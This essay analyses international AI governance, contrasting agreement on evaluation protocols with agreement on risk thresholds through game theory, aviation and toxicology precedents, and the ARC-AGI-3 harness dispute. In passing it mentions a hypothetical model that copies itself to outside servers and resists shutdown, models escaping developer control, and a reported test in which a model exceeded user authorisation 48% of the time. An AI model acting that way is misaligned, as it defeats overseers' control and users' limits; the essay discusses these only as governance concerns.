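# Agreeing on how to measure AI risk versus agreeing on how much risk is acceptable

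## What do states agree on when they agree on a measure, a threshold or a response?

Governments and companies test advanced AI systems for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do or tends to do, and a measure is the quantity it reports, such as the share of tasks completed. States have good reasons to want common evaluations, since developers sell the same models across borders and results from incompatible tests are hard to compare. But states that use an identical test may still disagree completely about which results are too dangerous and what a developer must do when a model produces one.

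In a hypothetical case, governments A and B each receive a copy of the same model and test it on the same 100 cyber tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it. Both find that the model completes 60. A concludes that the model should stay off the market, while B sees no reason to delay its release. The two governments could agree or disagree on at least seven separate things, which the phrase "disagree about AI risk" does not distinguish.

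| Step | Question for the two governments |
|---|---|
| Shared terms | Do we mean the same thing by "model", "task" and "completed"? |
| Shared protocol | Do we run the test in the same way? |
| Acceptance of a result | Do we both believe the 60? |
| Interpretation | How much danger does 60 imply? |
| Threshold | At what point must something happen? |
| Required response | What must happen? |
| Enforcement | Who checks, and what does a party that breaks the agreement face? |

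### From a score of 60 to a decision

States can agree on a term but mean different things by it. "The model" may be the bare system, or it may be the product that customers use, with filters that block dangerous requests. A model that completes 60 tasks without its filters might complete 5 with them on. Published documents already use terms differently. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that OpenAI used the name "risk thresholds" for limits that it defined by what a model can do, without specifying a probability or severity of harm.

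A protocol fixes the tasks, prompts, tools, number of attempts, scoring and reporting. The number of attempts alone can change the score a lot. Suppose the model has a 9% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and that attempts are independent. With one attempt per task, it completes about 9 of the 100 tasks. If it gets ten attempts and one success is enough, its chance on each task is $1-(1-0.09)^{10} \approx 0.61$, so it completes about 61. Elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance, can also change the score.

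Even with a common protocol, each government has to accept the other's result. A might suspect that the developer gave B an older version of the model. Scores can also differ by chance. If the 100 tasks are a random sample from a much larger stock, a score of 60 has a standard error of about five tasks. Scores of 56 and 64 could therefore easily come from models of equal ability, and the two governments would need a rule for treating them as the same finding. In this example, A and B both got 60, and each believes the other.

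A and B disagree about what a score of 60 means. Koessler and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how able they are, and how well society has prepared. Suppose A's hospitals and power companies run old software, and A estimates that releasing the model would raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack on its territory by 2 percentage points. B has better defences and estimates a rise of 0.2 percentage points for itself. Both estimates could be correct, since they concern different countries. Alternatively, B may believe that real attacks depend on the 40 tasks the model failed. That would be a factual dispute, which more testing might settle.

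Suppose that B's defences turn out to be no better than A's, and B adopts the estimate of 2 points. The test score still doesn't determine how much probability and severity of harm is acceptable in exchange for the benefits. A 2-point rise in the yearly chance of a billion-dollar loss amounts to an expected loss of $20 million a year. B is home to the developer and expects far more than that in wages and taxes, so it considers the risk worth taking. A has no developer, and it may also object to judging a rare disaster by its average cost. Koessler and colleagues identify three judgements of this kind behind any limit on risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how far the cost of safeguards should count, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these.

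Even if A and B agree on a threshold, say 50 tasks, they may expect different responses when a model passes it. A might expect the developer to halt the release, while B expects a letter to the regulator. The responses that Koessler and colleagues discuss range from notifying a board or a regulator, to deeper evaluations and extra safeguards, to refusing to let the activity proceed. Some of these are far more burdensome than others, so if states name a threshold but leave the response vague, they still have much of the bargaining ahead of them. Enforcement also requires that someone can find out whether B's developer released the model anyway, and that A can do something about it.

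Negotiators can take the steps in a different order or skip some. A and B could promise to notify each other of any model that completes more than 50 tasks, even if A thinks such a model is dangerous and B thinks it is safe. Agreement on an early step is therefore weak evidence of agreement on a later one.

### What a threshold can be set in

A threshold is a point fixed in advance at which a stated consequence follows. Regulators and developers have placed such points on several scales.

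The simplest measure is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Koessler and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act, under which a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps) counts as posing "systemic risk", and its provider takes on extra duties. Compute is easy to measure and to forecast before training starts, but it is only indirectly linked to harm, since more compute tends to give more capability, which tends to give more risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an industry brief, adds that better algorithms may let developers build high-risk systems with less compute than once thought necessary. A compute threshold could then miss small dangerous models and leave evaluators with too many large harmless ones to examine. Both sources would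 use compute only as a first filter.

Capability thresholds are set by what a model can do. The Forum's example is a system that gives clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Capability thresholds are the most common kind in safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers link their models' capabilities to safeguards and decisions.

A risk threshold limits the estimated probability and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues sketch one for cybercrime: the likelihood that criminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. In principle, such a threshold limits what everyone cares about, and it lets a regulator hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard. In practice, they argue, nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably enough to base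 decisions on the estimates alone. A developer that must stay below a risk limit also has an incentive to produce low estimates.

They would therefore use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. One first decides how much risk is tolerable, then models how a capability could lead to harm, and then finds the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. Governments A and B could both follow these steps and still set different capability thresholds. If both accept a rise of at most 1 percentage point in the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack, A might calculate a threshold of 45 tasks because its networks are weak, and B a threshold of 80 because its networks are strong. The score of 60 would then exceed A's threshold but not B's.

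Red lines are stricter because they mark a capability or behaviour as unacceptable whatever safeguards surround it. For example, a rule might forbid anyone from running a model able to copy itself to outside servers and resist shutdown, however well guarded the building. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar idea, a top tier of risk that is unacceptable under any circumstances. But a developer can move a system out of that tier by adding safeguards, since these lower risk, whereas safeguards make no difference to a red line drawn on capability.

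The term "capability threshold" is also ambiguous. The Frontier Model Forum defines it as a capability at which a model may pose unacceptable risk "absent mitigation measures", which describes the model alone. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a session held with the UK AI Security Institute at the AI Action Summit, following an expert survey on the same subject. It uses the term for a threshold that maps capabilities to corresponding mitigations, but notes that others define it by capability only and treat the mitigations as a response. If two states jointly declare that 50 tasks is a capability threshold, they commit themselves to a description of dangerous models under the narrow definition, and also to the safeguards such models need under the broad one.

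### One in a billion

Civil aviation has thresholds stated directly as risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, and under its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), each catastrophic failure condition in a transport aircraft should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour, or less. "Catastrophic" means that two or more people would die, usually with the loss of the airplane. Less severe failures have looser limits, on the order of one in ten million for "hazardous" conditions and one in 100,000 for "major" ones. The limit applies to each failure condition separately, not to crashes per aircraft, although people often quote it that way.

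The number came from a mixture of counting and choosing, as an account from the International Federation of Airworthiness shows. About a tenth of accidents seemed to involve aircraft systems, which worked out at four accidents in every 10 million hours. The people who set the objective wanted flying to become safer and aimed for fewer than one. They then assumed that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions capable of causing a fatal accident, and shared the target among them:

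$$\frac{10^{-7}\ \text{per hour}}{100} = 10^{-9}\ \text{per hour}$$

The figure of four was an estimate from accident records, while "fewer than one" was a decision about how much safety to ask for. If they had settled for two, the same arithmetic would have given two in a billion.

The FAA treats the figure only as a guideline. Meeting it is some evidence that a design complies, but may not be enough. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

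People disagree about whether AI could have a limit of this sort. The Frontier Model Forum observes that aviation regulators work from empirical data and well-understood failure modes, whereas AI has little historical data, may fail in unprecedented ways, and causes harm through social interactions that are hard to model. Participants in the OECD session raised similar difficulties, but some of them replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. Their reply shows that states need not wait for a mature technology before they debate how safe is safe enough, though it helps less with determining whether a particular system meets the limit.

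### Finding out and deciding

The distinction between measuring a danger and deciding what to do about it is much older than advanced AI. In the 1970s and early 1980s, American regulators fought bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances, and Congress asked for a study of how agencies judged such hazards. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), separates risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment uses factual evidence to characterise the health effects of exposure, while risk management weighs the possible policies, together with economic, social and political concerns, and picks one. The committee treated judgements about acceptable risk and reasonable cost as part of risk management.

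Under this scheme, A and B are doing assessment when they run the 100 tasks, accept the result of 60 and estimate the danger. They move on to management when they choose a threshold and a response.

The committee acknowledged that value judgements enter the assessment too. Toxicologists usually test animals at high doses and must then extrapolate to the low doses people encounter. Several mathematical models may fit the animal data about equally well but give very different results at doses below those tested. For one cancer-causing nitrosamine, an earlier Council report had used three such models to estimate the dose that would give cancer to one rat in a million. The estimates were 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, a ninetyfold spread. Where science does not favour one model, an assessor who wants to err on the side of protection can choose the lowest estimate, while an agency that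 would rather not regulate can choose a higher one. The committee added that scientists may make such choices without noticing, because fact, experience and personal values are hard to separate.

Likewise, in AI testing, the choice of whether to allow a model one attempt or ten, and how much effort to put into elicitation, depends partly on whether it is worse to miss a dangerous ability or to overstate it. I think the objection is too strong only if someone takes it to abolish the distinction between measuring risk and deciding how much is acceptable. How many tasks the model completed under these rules is still a separate question from whether that is too many, even when values helped to shape the rules.

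Consistent with this reading, the committee recommended uniform guidelines under which agencies would choose among the disputed methods in advance, and it rejected moving assessment into a body separate from the regulators. A shared AI protocol works similarly, since A and B can adopt ten attempts as a rule without agreeing on why ten is right. But the committee warned that even considerable improvements in assessment would not end the controversy over regulatory action, which it attributed partly to costs and benefits that fall unequally on different groups.

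That inequality is one reason to expect states to treat a protocol and a costly response differently. In a coordination problem, each party wants to do what the others do, so nobody has a reason to leave an agreement once it is reached. In a collaboration problem, all parties gain from joint restraint, but each gains more by breaking it while the others comply. Agreeing on a common way to count completed cyber tasks looks, at first sight, like a coordination problem. Promising to withhold a profitable model that completes 60 of those tasks looks like a collaboration problem.

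## Why might a shared measure enforce itself when a shared threshold does not?

No authority above governments A and B could punish either for breaking a promise, so an agreement between them lasts only as long as each prefers keeping it to leaving it. In the 1980s, two political scientists explained why some agreements meet this condition more easily than others. Stein's *Coordination and collaboration* (1982) distinguishes problems that a convention can solve from problems that require policing, and Snidal's *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) compares the two using game theory. Neither paper is about AI, so applying their argument to it requires assumptions about what governments gain and lose from testing and restraint.

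Stein assumes that states look after themselves, answer to nobody, and care about how well they do rather than how far ahead of the others they are. Such states often need no agreement, since each may get the result it wants by deciding alone. An agreement becomes attractive when separate decisions could leave them all worse off than a joint one.

In a coordination problem, the states all want to avoid the same outcome. A pilot and an air traffic controller with no common language may cause a crash, and any common language would prevent it. International civil aviation settled on English as the fallback. Nobody needs to threaten pilots into using it, because a pilot who refused would endanger their own aircraft.

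The classic collaboration problem is the prisoners' dilemma, in which each side is tempted to cheat. One of Stein's examples is the nuclear arms limits that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated in the SALT talks. Such agreements have to define cheating, make it observable, and set procedures for checking.

Stein concludes that coordination agreements are self-enforcing and collaboration agreements are not. He defines "self-enforcing" strictly, to mean that a state that leaves is immediately worse off as a direct result of leaving. An agreement that a state stays in only because it fears later retaliation doesn't qualify, although the economist Lester Telser would have called that self-enforcing too.

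Snidal objected to scholars' tendency to treat the prisoners' dilemma as the only problem of cooperation. He offered the coordination game as a supplement and argued that solving the two problems leads to institutions that differ in how formal, stable and adaptable they are.

### Choosing a protocol and keeping a promise

Suppose governments A and B must each choose a protocol for testing cyber abilities. Protocol X allows one attempt per task and protocol Y allows ten. If both choose the same protocol, each can use the other's results and developers need only one set of tests, so each government gets a payoff of 3. If they choose differently, each gets 1. The numbers are illustrative, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

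| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses Y** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Once both use X, a government that switches to Y immediately drops from 3 to 1, even if the other does nothing. The same is true in reverse if both use Y. Either protocol therefore meets Stein's definition, but A and B still have to agree on one, and in practice they may prefer different ones.

This stability also makes a protocol hard to replace. Suppose models become able to complete nearly every task in X, so that matching on X is worth only 2 to each government, while matching on a new protocol Z would be worth 3. A government that moves to Z alone gets 1, so both may stay with the outdated test until they arrange to switch together.

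Now suppose A and B have agreed to withhold any model that completes more than 50 of the 100 tasks. Each can comply or defect.

| | B complies | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A government that defects alone gets a payoff of 4 because its developer has the market to itself. The government that complied gets 1 because it loses the sales and still faces criminals who use the other country's model. If both defect, each gets 2 because it has some sales and a lot of risk.

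If B complies, A gets 3 by complying and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 1 by complying and 2 by defecting. A does better by defecting either way, and so does B, so both defect and get 2, although both would have preferred 3. Signing a treaty doesn't help unless it changes some of these payoffs or lets the governments respond to cheating.

Both tables assume that governments care about their own returns. If each wanted only to be ahead of the other, neither would care whether their protocols matched, because the two payoffs are equal in every cell of the first table. In the second table, the two governments are level whether both comply or both defect, so they would have no common interest in restraint. Stein reaches the same conclusion about the prisoners' dilemma. Two governments that saw AI only as a race would therefore have trouble with both kinds of agreement.

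People use the word "standard" for solutions to two kinds of problem. *International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) treats network externalities, where something becomes more useful as more people adopt it, as coordination problems. It treats traditional externalities, where one party's conduct harms others, as prisoners' dilemmas, and argues that different mixtures of private and public governance suit different cases. A common plug size would address the first kind of problem, and a limit on factory smoke would address the second. By analogy, a protocol for counting the tasks a model completes resembles the plug size, and a ban on releasing models that complete more than 50 resembles the smoke limit.

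However, a standard's role can change after people adopt it. Büthe (2010), in *Standards for Global Markets*, points out that standards are not mandatory until a law or regulation uses them as its technical basis. If A's parliament bars any model that scores above 50 under protocol Y, a developer whose model scores 52 could gain or lose a lot of money depending on how testers run Y.

### When repeated dealings sustain restraint

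A and B will deal with each other many times, so each can respond if the other cheats. Suppose both comply until one notices that the other has cheated, and then both defect forever. Let $d$ be the discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. If $d$ is 0.9, a government values a payoff of 1 next year at 0.9 now, because it is impatient or thinks the dealings may end before then.

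If both comply forever, each receives a total of

$$3+3d+3d^2+\dots=\frac{3}{1-d}$$

If A cheats and B takes $k$ periods to notice, A receives 4 in each of those periods and 2 in every period afterwards. Its total is

$$\frac{4(1-d^k)+2d^k}{1-d}=\frac{4-2d^k}{1-d}$$

Compliance is at least as good as cheating when $3\ge 4-2d^k$, which gives

$$d^k\ge\frac{4-3}{4-2}=0.5$$

If B notices after one period, $d$ must be at least 0.5. If B takes four periods, $d$ must be at least $0.5^{1/4}\approx 0.84$, and if B takes twelve, about 0.94.

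Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives a condition of the same form. An agreement is easier to enforce when states care more about the future, when they detect and respond to cheating faster, when they gain less from cheating, and when failed cooperation would hurt them more. He also finds that lopsided agreements between equally powerful states are harder to enforce, because the state with the worse deal is more tempted to renege.

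Restraint on AI could easily be lopsided. Suppose mutual compliance is worth 3.5 to A but only 2.5 to B, which is home to the developer. B's condition becomes

$$d^k\ge\frac{4-2.5}{4-2}=0.75$$

B will then comply only if its discount factor is at least 0.75 when A notices cheating after one period, or about 0.93 when A takes four periods to notice. A would comply with a much lower discount factor, but the agreement holds only if both governments comply.

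Stein doubted that repetition would often be enough between states. States can disappear, so their leaders may see the game as finite, and when the stakes are high they may fear exploitation too much to cooperate without a formal agreement. The calculation above is quite sensitive to the chance that the dealings will end. Suppose a government values a guaranteed payoff next year at 0.95 of one today and expects a 10% chance each year of an ending. Its $d$ is $0.95\times0.9=0.855$, barely enough to sustain cooperation if cheating goes unnoticed for four years. With a 20% chance, $d$ falls to 0.76 and the government would cheat.

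The rule also works only if the cheater loses something once the other government notices. Suppose a few periods of cheating gave A a lasting lead, worth 3 per period even after B retaliated. The condition would become $d^k\ge(4-3)/(4-3)=1$, which no government that discounts the future can meet, however quickly B notices after the first period. B would have to detect A's preparations for a release before the release gave A any advantage.

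B might also hesitate to retaliate, because that would mean releasing dangerous models of its own, and both governments would do better by forgiving the offence and going back to 3. Morrow (1994), in *Modeling the forms of international cooperation*, notes that tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other side's last move, has a similar weakness, because a state is better off not carrying out the punishment. If A expects B to forgive, it has less reason to comply. Banning A's models from B's market might be a more believable penalty, since it wouldn't add to the danger.

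### How a measure can help to enforce a threshold

A shared measure helps establish what counts as cheating. A promise to withhold models that complete more than 50 tasks is ambiguous, since changing the number of attempts alone can take a model from 9 completed tasks to 61. Without a common protocol, B could release such a model and sincerely claim to have complied, while A accused it of cheating.

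Agreement on the protocol could also shorten the delay before a government responds. Suppose A and B both have a discount factor of 0.7, and need four periods to find out about a release, test the model and finish arguing about the result. Then $d^k=0.7^4\approx0.24$, which is below 0.5, so the promise to withhold dangerous models fails. If a common protocol and prompt access to new models cut the delay to one period, $d^k$ is 0.7 and the promise holds. A lone defector still gets 4 until the other side notices, but not for long enough to make cheating worthwhile.

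Fearon, who treats bargaining over terms and enforcing them as linked phases of one negotiation, observes that satellites made new arms treaties feasible by making monitoring possible. A test protocol only describes what to do with a model that testers already have, so it cannot find hidden models the way satellites could find missiles. If B's developer uses an undeclared model inside its own data centre, the delay in detecting it depends on inspections, leaks and spying, and a better protocol may not shorten it.

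Measurement error creates another difficulty. With a standard error of about five tasks, a model whose long-run average is 47 could easily score 52. Suppose that governments notice cheating after one period, but that in each period there is also a probability $q$ that a false alarm sets off permanent defection. Cooperation then survives to the next period with probability $1-q$ even if everyone is honest, and the condition for compliance becomes

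$$d(1-q)\ge0.5$$

$d$ must be at least 0.56 if the chance of a false alarm is 10%, and at least 0.71 if it is 30%. The governments could retest before accusing each other, which would reduce false alarms but give a real cheater more time.

### Notices and secrets

In the restraint table, complying always lowers a government's payoff by 1, and the other's compliance always raises it by 2. The required value of 0.5 is this loss divided by this gain. The same ratio applies to any agreement in which each side loses a fixed amount by complying and gains a larger fixed amount from the other's compliance, so readers can use it to compare agreements that aren't clearly about either a measure or a threshold.

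One such agreement is a threshold that triggers only a notice. If a model completes more than 50 tasks, B must tell A, but may then do as it likes. Suppose sending a notice lowers B's payoff by 0.1, because of paperwork and some embarrassment, and receiving one raises it by 2, because the warning gives a government time to protect its hospitals. The condition is $d^k\ge0.05$, so B needs a discount factor of only 0.47 even if A takes four periods to discover that B has kept quiet.

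This agreement still isn't self-enforcing by Stein's definition, because B is 0.1 better off today if it stays silent. It would be self-enforcing if notifying A also brought B an immediate benefit worth more than 0.1, such as help from A's engineers in fixing flaws in software that both countries use. B would then notify A without any threat of retaliation. But B could lose much more than 0.1 by notifying A. If the model belongs to a secret military project, or if A is likely to respond by demanding a halt, B may find it almost as hard to send the notice as to withhold the model.

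Secrets can also turn the choice of measure into a collaboration problem. Suppose a full cyber test requires each government to show the other which software flaws its models found and how its testers got the best performance out of those models. Each wants to see the other's results but would rather withhold its own. Suppose also that full disclosure lowers a government's payoff by 0.5, the other's disclosure raises it by 2, and each gets 1 if both hold back.

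| | B discloses | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A discloses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.5, 3 |
| **A holds back** | 3, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Holding back is now better for each of A and B, whatever the other does. They therefore face a prisoners' dilemma over a test, although repeated dealings can solve it more easily than the dilemma over withholding models. The last row below adds a case in which restraint means giving up a large commercial or military lead.

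| What each government must do | Cost of complying | Benefit if the other complies | Lowest $d$ if cheating goes unnoticed for 1 period | Lowest $d$ for 4 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a notice | 0.1 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Disclose full test results | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Withhold a model | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Withhold a model that offers a large lead | 1.8 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Nobody knows these costs and benefits in real negotiations, but the way states break an agreement can hint at them. Stein argues that a state dissatisfied with a coordination agreement leaves it openly, to push the others towards a different arrangement. Secret cheating makes sense only if a state gains from the others' continued compliance. If A and B argue in public about whether to allow one attempt or ten, they probably have a coordination problem. They do not have one if B announces ten attempts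 but secretly runs three. For the model that succeeds on 9% of attempts, that would lower the score from 61 to about 25, below a threshold of 50.

The same issue can also shift from one kind of problem to the other. Stein describes how countries used to claim unused radio frequencies and register them, since everyone wanted to avoid interference. As the number of countries grew and the band filled up, some risked having no frequency. These countries preferred interference to not broadcasting, hoping the other broadcaster would give up, and they called for planned allocation. A shared AI test could change in the same way if its scores began to determine which developers may sell their models.

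### If each government would comply once the other did

The payoffs in the restraint table may not match what governments want. The table gives the highest payoff to a government that releases a dangerous model while the other holds back, but a government that expects the model to cause disasters at home may not want to release it even then. Suppose releasing alone is worth 2.5 instead of 4, and the other payoffs stay the same.

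| | B complies | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A defects** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. Each government prefers to comply if the other complies, and to defect if the other defects. If A thinks B will comply with probability $p$, A expects a payoff of $3p+1(1-p)=1+2p$ from complying and $2.5p+2(1-p)=2+0.5p$ from defecting. Complying is better when $p$ is greater than two-thirds. In a single-round prisoners' dilemma, A does better by defecting even if it is certain that B will comply.

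Stein thinks that states in this position can reach the result they both prefer if each knows what the other wants. In his example, some states extradite fugitives on an informal understanding that others will do the same, while other states first want a treaty, whose only function is to provide assurance.

If thresholds pose an assurance problem, a shared measure could do much more than shorten the delay before retaliation. Test results showing that B has released nothing above 50 might raise A's estimate of $p$ past two-thirds, and A would then want to comply anyway. But A couldn't tell from the results why B had complied. B may be afraid of the model or waiting for a more profitable moment to release it, and A would see the same scores in both cases.

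The two games differ in whether a government would release a model above the threshold if it were certain that nobody else would. This probably depends on the danger. A model that might escape its developer's control threatens the country that runs it, so that country's government has its own reasons to hold back. A model that helps criminals break into old hospital software mainly threatens countries with old hospital software, so the developer's home government may be happy to be the only one releasing such a model. Trading partners could try to deter that government by closing their markets to the developer after a lone release, which might lower the payoff from 4 to 2.5, but they would have to notice the release and be willing to act.

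A and B may also differ. Suppose A has weak networks and the payoffs of the assurance game, while B has strong networks and the payoffs of the prisoners' dilemma. B defects whatever A does, A defects because it expects B to, and both get 2 when they could have had 3. Stein expects agreements in such cases to place different requirements on the parties, because only one has to give up the choice that is always best for it. B would have to accept monitoring strict enough to convince A that B was complying, while A would need little more than that assurance to comply.

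## Who gains and who loses from the choice of measure?

In the earlier example, governments A and B each got a payoff of 3 if they chose the same protocol, whether X or Y. Real governments are rarely that indifferent. A may have trained its testers on X for years, while B's developers may face fewer burdens under Y. Both governments would still rather use the same test than different ones, but A would prefer X and B would prefer Y. This is a distributional conflict, a disagreement over which of several mutually beneficial agreements to choose.

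In 1991 the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that scholars of cooperation had paid too little attention to such conflicts. They mostly asked how institutions help states escape outcomes that are bad for everyone. In international communications, Krasner found that states often agreed on what to avoid but fought over which of the better outcomes to have. Those outcomes lay on what economists call the "Pareto frontier", the set of agreements that nobody can improve for one party without hurting another. The states' relative power mostly determined which point on the frontier they reached.

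Where power was very unequal and states disagreed about basic principles, they made no common rules. Krasner's examples were radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites), where the stronger states did as they pleased. States did create rules for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, because no state could get what it wanted by acting alone. Before the 1970s, countries sharing the spectrum mainly had to avoid interfering with each other, which caused little conflict. New technologies then changed what states wanted and how much power they had, and states began to fight over shares, as in the crowded radio band that Stein described.

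### Matching on unequal terms

Suppose A now gets 4 and B gets 2 if both choose X, A gets 2 and B gets 4 if both choose Y, and each still gets 1 if their choices don't match.

| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses Y** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

If both use X, B has the worse deal but would drop from 2 to 1 by leaving. The agreement is therefore still self-enforcing by Stein's definition. The difficulty comes earlier. Suppose the two governments are planning for the next ten years, and A believes that B will give in eventually. If A accepts Y at once, it gets 2 a year, or 20 in total. If it holds out for $k$ years and then gets X, its total is

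$$k+4(10-k)=40-3k$$

This is more than 20 whenever $k$ is below 6.7, so A would accept more than six years of incompatible tests if it were sure of winning. B can make the same calculation about Y, but A and B can't both be right to expect to win.

A party with enough market power can get its preferred protocol without negotiating. Suppose A's market is so large that developers will run A's test whatever B does, so that a mismatch is worth 3 to A instead of 1. A then does better with X whether B uses X (4 against 3) or Y (3 against 2). B can see this, so it adopts X and gets 2 instead of the 1 it would get from a mismatch.

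None of this refutes the view that coordination is self-enforcing. Keohane (2010) points out in *Stephen Krasner* that Krasner admitted his argument was logically consistent with the institutional theory he criticised. Krasner wanted to explain why the benefits of cooperation are so skewed. Applied to AI testing, his argument implies that a shared protocol may be stable and still be a bad deal for some countries that use it.

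Büthe and Walter Mattli dispute that power decides who gets the better deal. In 2001 and 2002 they surveyed firms in the United States and Europe about product standards. Large majorities in both places expected international bodies to develop more of these standards. But 93% of the European respondents thought standards should be developed "first and foremost" at the international level, compared with 52% of the Americans. The two regions were about equally powerful, so a theory based on power would predict they'd be about equally content.

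In *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli conclude that influence over international standards depends on getting information early and presenting a single national position, rather than on a state's economic power. By their account, most European countries have one national standards body, which tells firms about new proposals and represents the country abroad. The United States has hundreds of competing bodies that share news of proposals only with their own members. International committees settle the scope of a standard early and seldom reopen it, so firms that hear late have little influence.

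The survey doesn't fully support that conclusion. It measured how firms felt about international standards, which is only indirect evidence of whose specifications were adopted, and it compared two equally powerful regions, which can't show what happens when a strong state faces a weak one. Still, the survey suggests that a mid-sized country with good testers and an early seat on the committee could have more say over an AI protocol than its economy would predict. Countries with no testers would have very little say, since taking part requires money, time and expertise.

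### What goes into an AI protocol

In a real AI protocol, the choice between X and Y is made up of smaller choices. Companies and testers have written down some of their preferences, but those of governments mostly have to be inferred from what they stand to gain or lose.

Testers can't cover every hazard, so someone has to choose which ones to test for. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) describes a stark disparity between countries that develop frontier AI and countries that mainly use AI made elsewhere. A country in the first group might want to test whether models can help someone make biological weapons, since its government would worry about enemies getting hold of the technology. A country that imports its models might care more about whether they give bad medical advice or help fraudsters. These preferences are inferences from the two groups' positions.

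The choice of test languages could divide the same countries, though this too is an inference. Suppose a model's filters block 95% of dangerous requests in English but only 70% in Swahili. A test in English would show 5% getting through, and Kenya would not learn that 30% get through in Swahili. But translating 100 tasks into ten languages produces 1,000 tasks to run and score, and countries whose languages are already covered may not want to pay for that.

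A demand for local tests can also be protectionist. Büthe and Mattli recount that in 1986 a Japanese standard required skis to meet specifications that no foreign manufacturer met, ostensibly because Japanese snow was different. The differences between languages such as Swahili and English are real, but a government could still require tests in a language in which only its own developer's models perform well.

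Protocols must also specify whether to test the bare model or the whole product, and whether to leave its safeguards on. If filters cut the model's score from 60 cyber tasks to 5, as in the earlier example, a developer facing a threshold of 50 would presumably want them on. A government that expects criminals to steal the model or get round its filters would presumably want them off. No source records either preference, but published results show why the condition matters. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it reported a test of whether models go beyond what their users authorised when a task is very hard or impossible. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", compared with 0% for Astra. The sentence reporting these results specifies the safeguards only for Sol, so it doesn't show whether the two models ran under the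 same conditions.

Testing one product at a time may also be too narrow. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objected that the first version of Anthropic's safety framework focused on catastrophes caused by individual models. Someone could combine several models, each of which had passed its own test, to do what none could do alone. A protocol that covered combinations would catch more of these cases, but developers would have to help test their rivals' products together with their own, which they would probably resist.

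### 62.7% or 99.9%

Two other choices, how hard testers should try and which humans they should compare a model with, have already caused public disagreement. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar computer games whose rules and goal a model has to work out by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, originally ran every company's models in the same plain harness. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information and determines what it can remember.

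OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that this harness held GPT-5.6 Sol back. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to figure out the game again every time, and it dropped the oldest messages once the record grew long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages instead raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The paper recommended these settings, which OpenAI also uses in its own products, to anyone comparing models.

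ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra in both a plain harness and one with OpenAI's memory features. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored at most 62.7% in the plain harness, in a run that cost $26,098, and 99.9% with the memory features, for $18,817. Scores in the plain harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning testers allowed. With the memory features, Astra never scored below 96.7%, even with the reasoning effort set to "none".

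ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test for dangerous abilities, but if a law restricted any model that scored above 80% on it, Astra would be restricted under one harness and not under the other. OpenAI has a documented preference for settings that raise its scores, because high scores attract customers. Under such a law, it would have reason to favour the plain harness, which produces the lower score, the opposite of its position in July.

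There are good arguments for both harnesses. ARC Prize values the plain one because it treats all providers alike. A government worried about misuse would probably choose the one that gets the best performance from the model, since criminals can use memory features too. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the better-scoring harness relies on documented features that any software developer can use.

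ARC Prize decided to publish both scores from now on. Countries that disagree about product standards often can't keep both. In *All or Nothing*, Urpelainen (2009) argues that states try to impose their domestic standards on each other, and that the designs often differ too much to blend. In one of his examples, having all of an asset is worth 1 and having half is worth only a quarter, so both sides would rather toss a coin for the whole thing than split it. Using two measures side by side is easier, since running Astra both ways cost about $45,000 and anyone can read both results. But an 80% threshold needs to specify which score counts, so A and B would face the same disagreement again once they wanted the measure to trigger anything.

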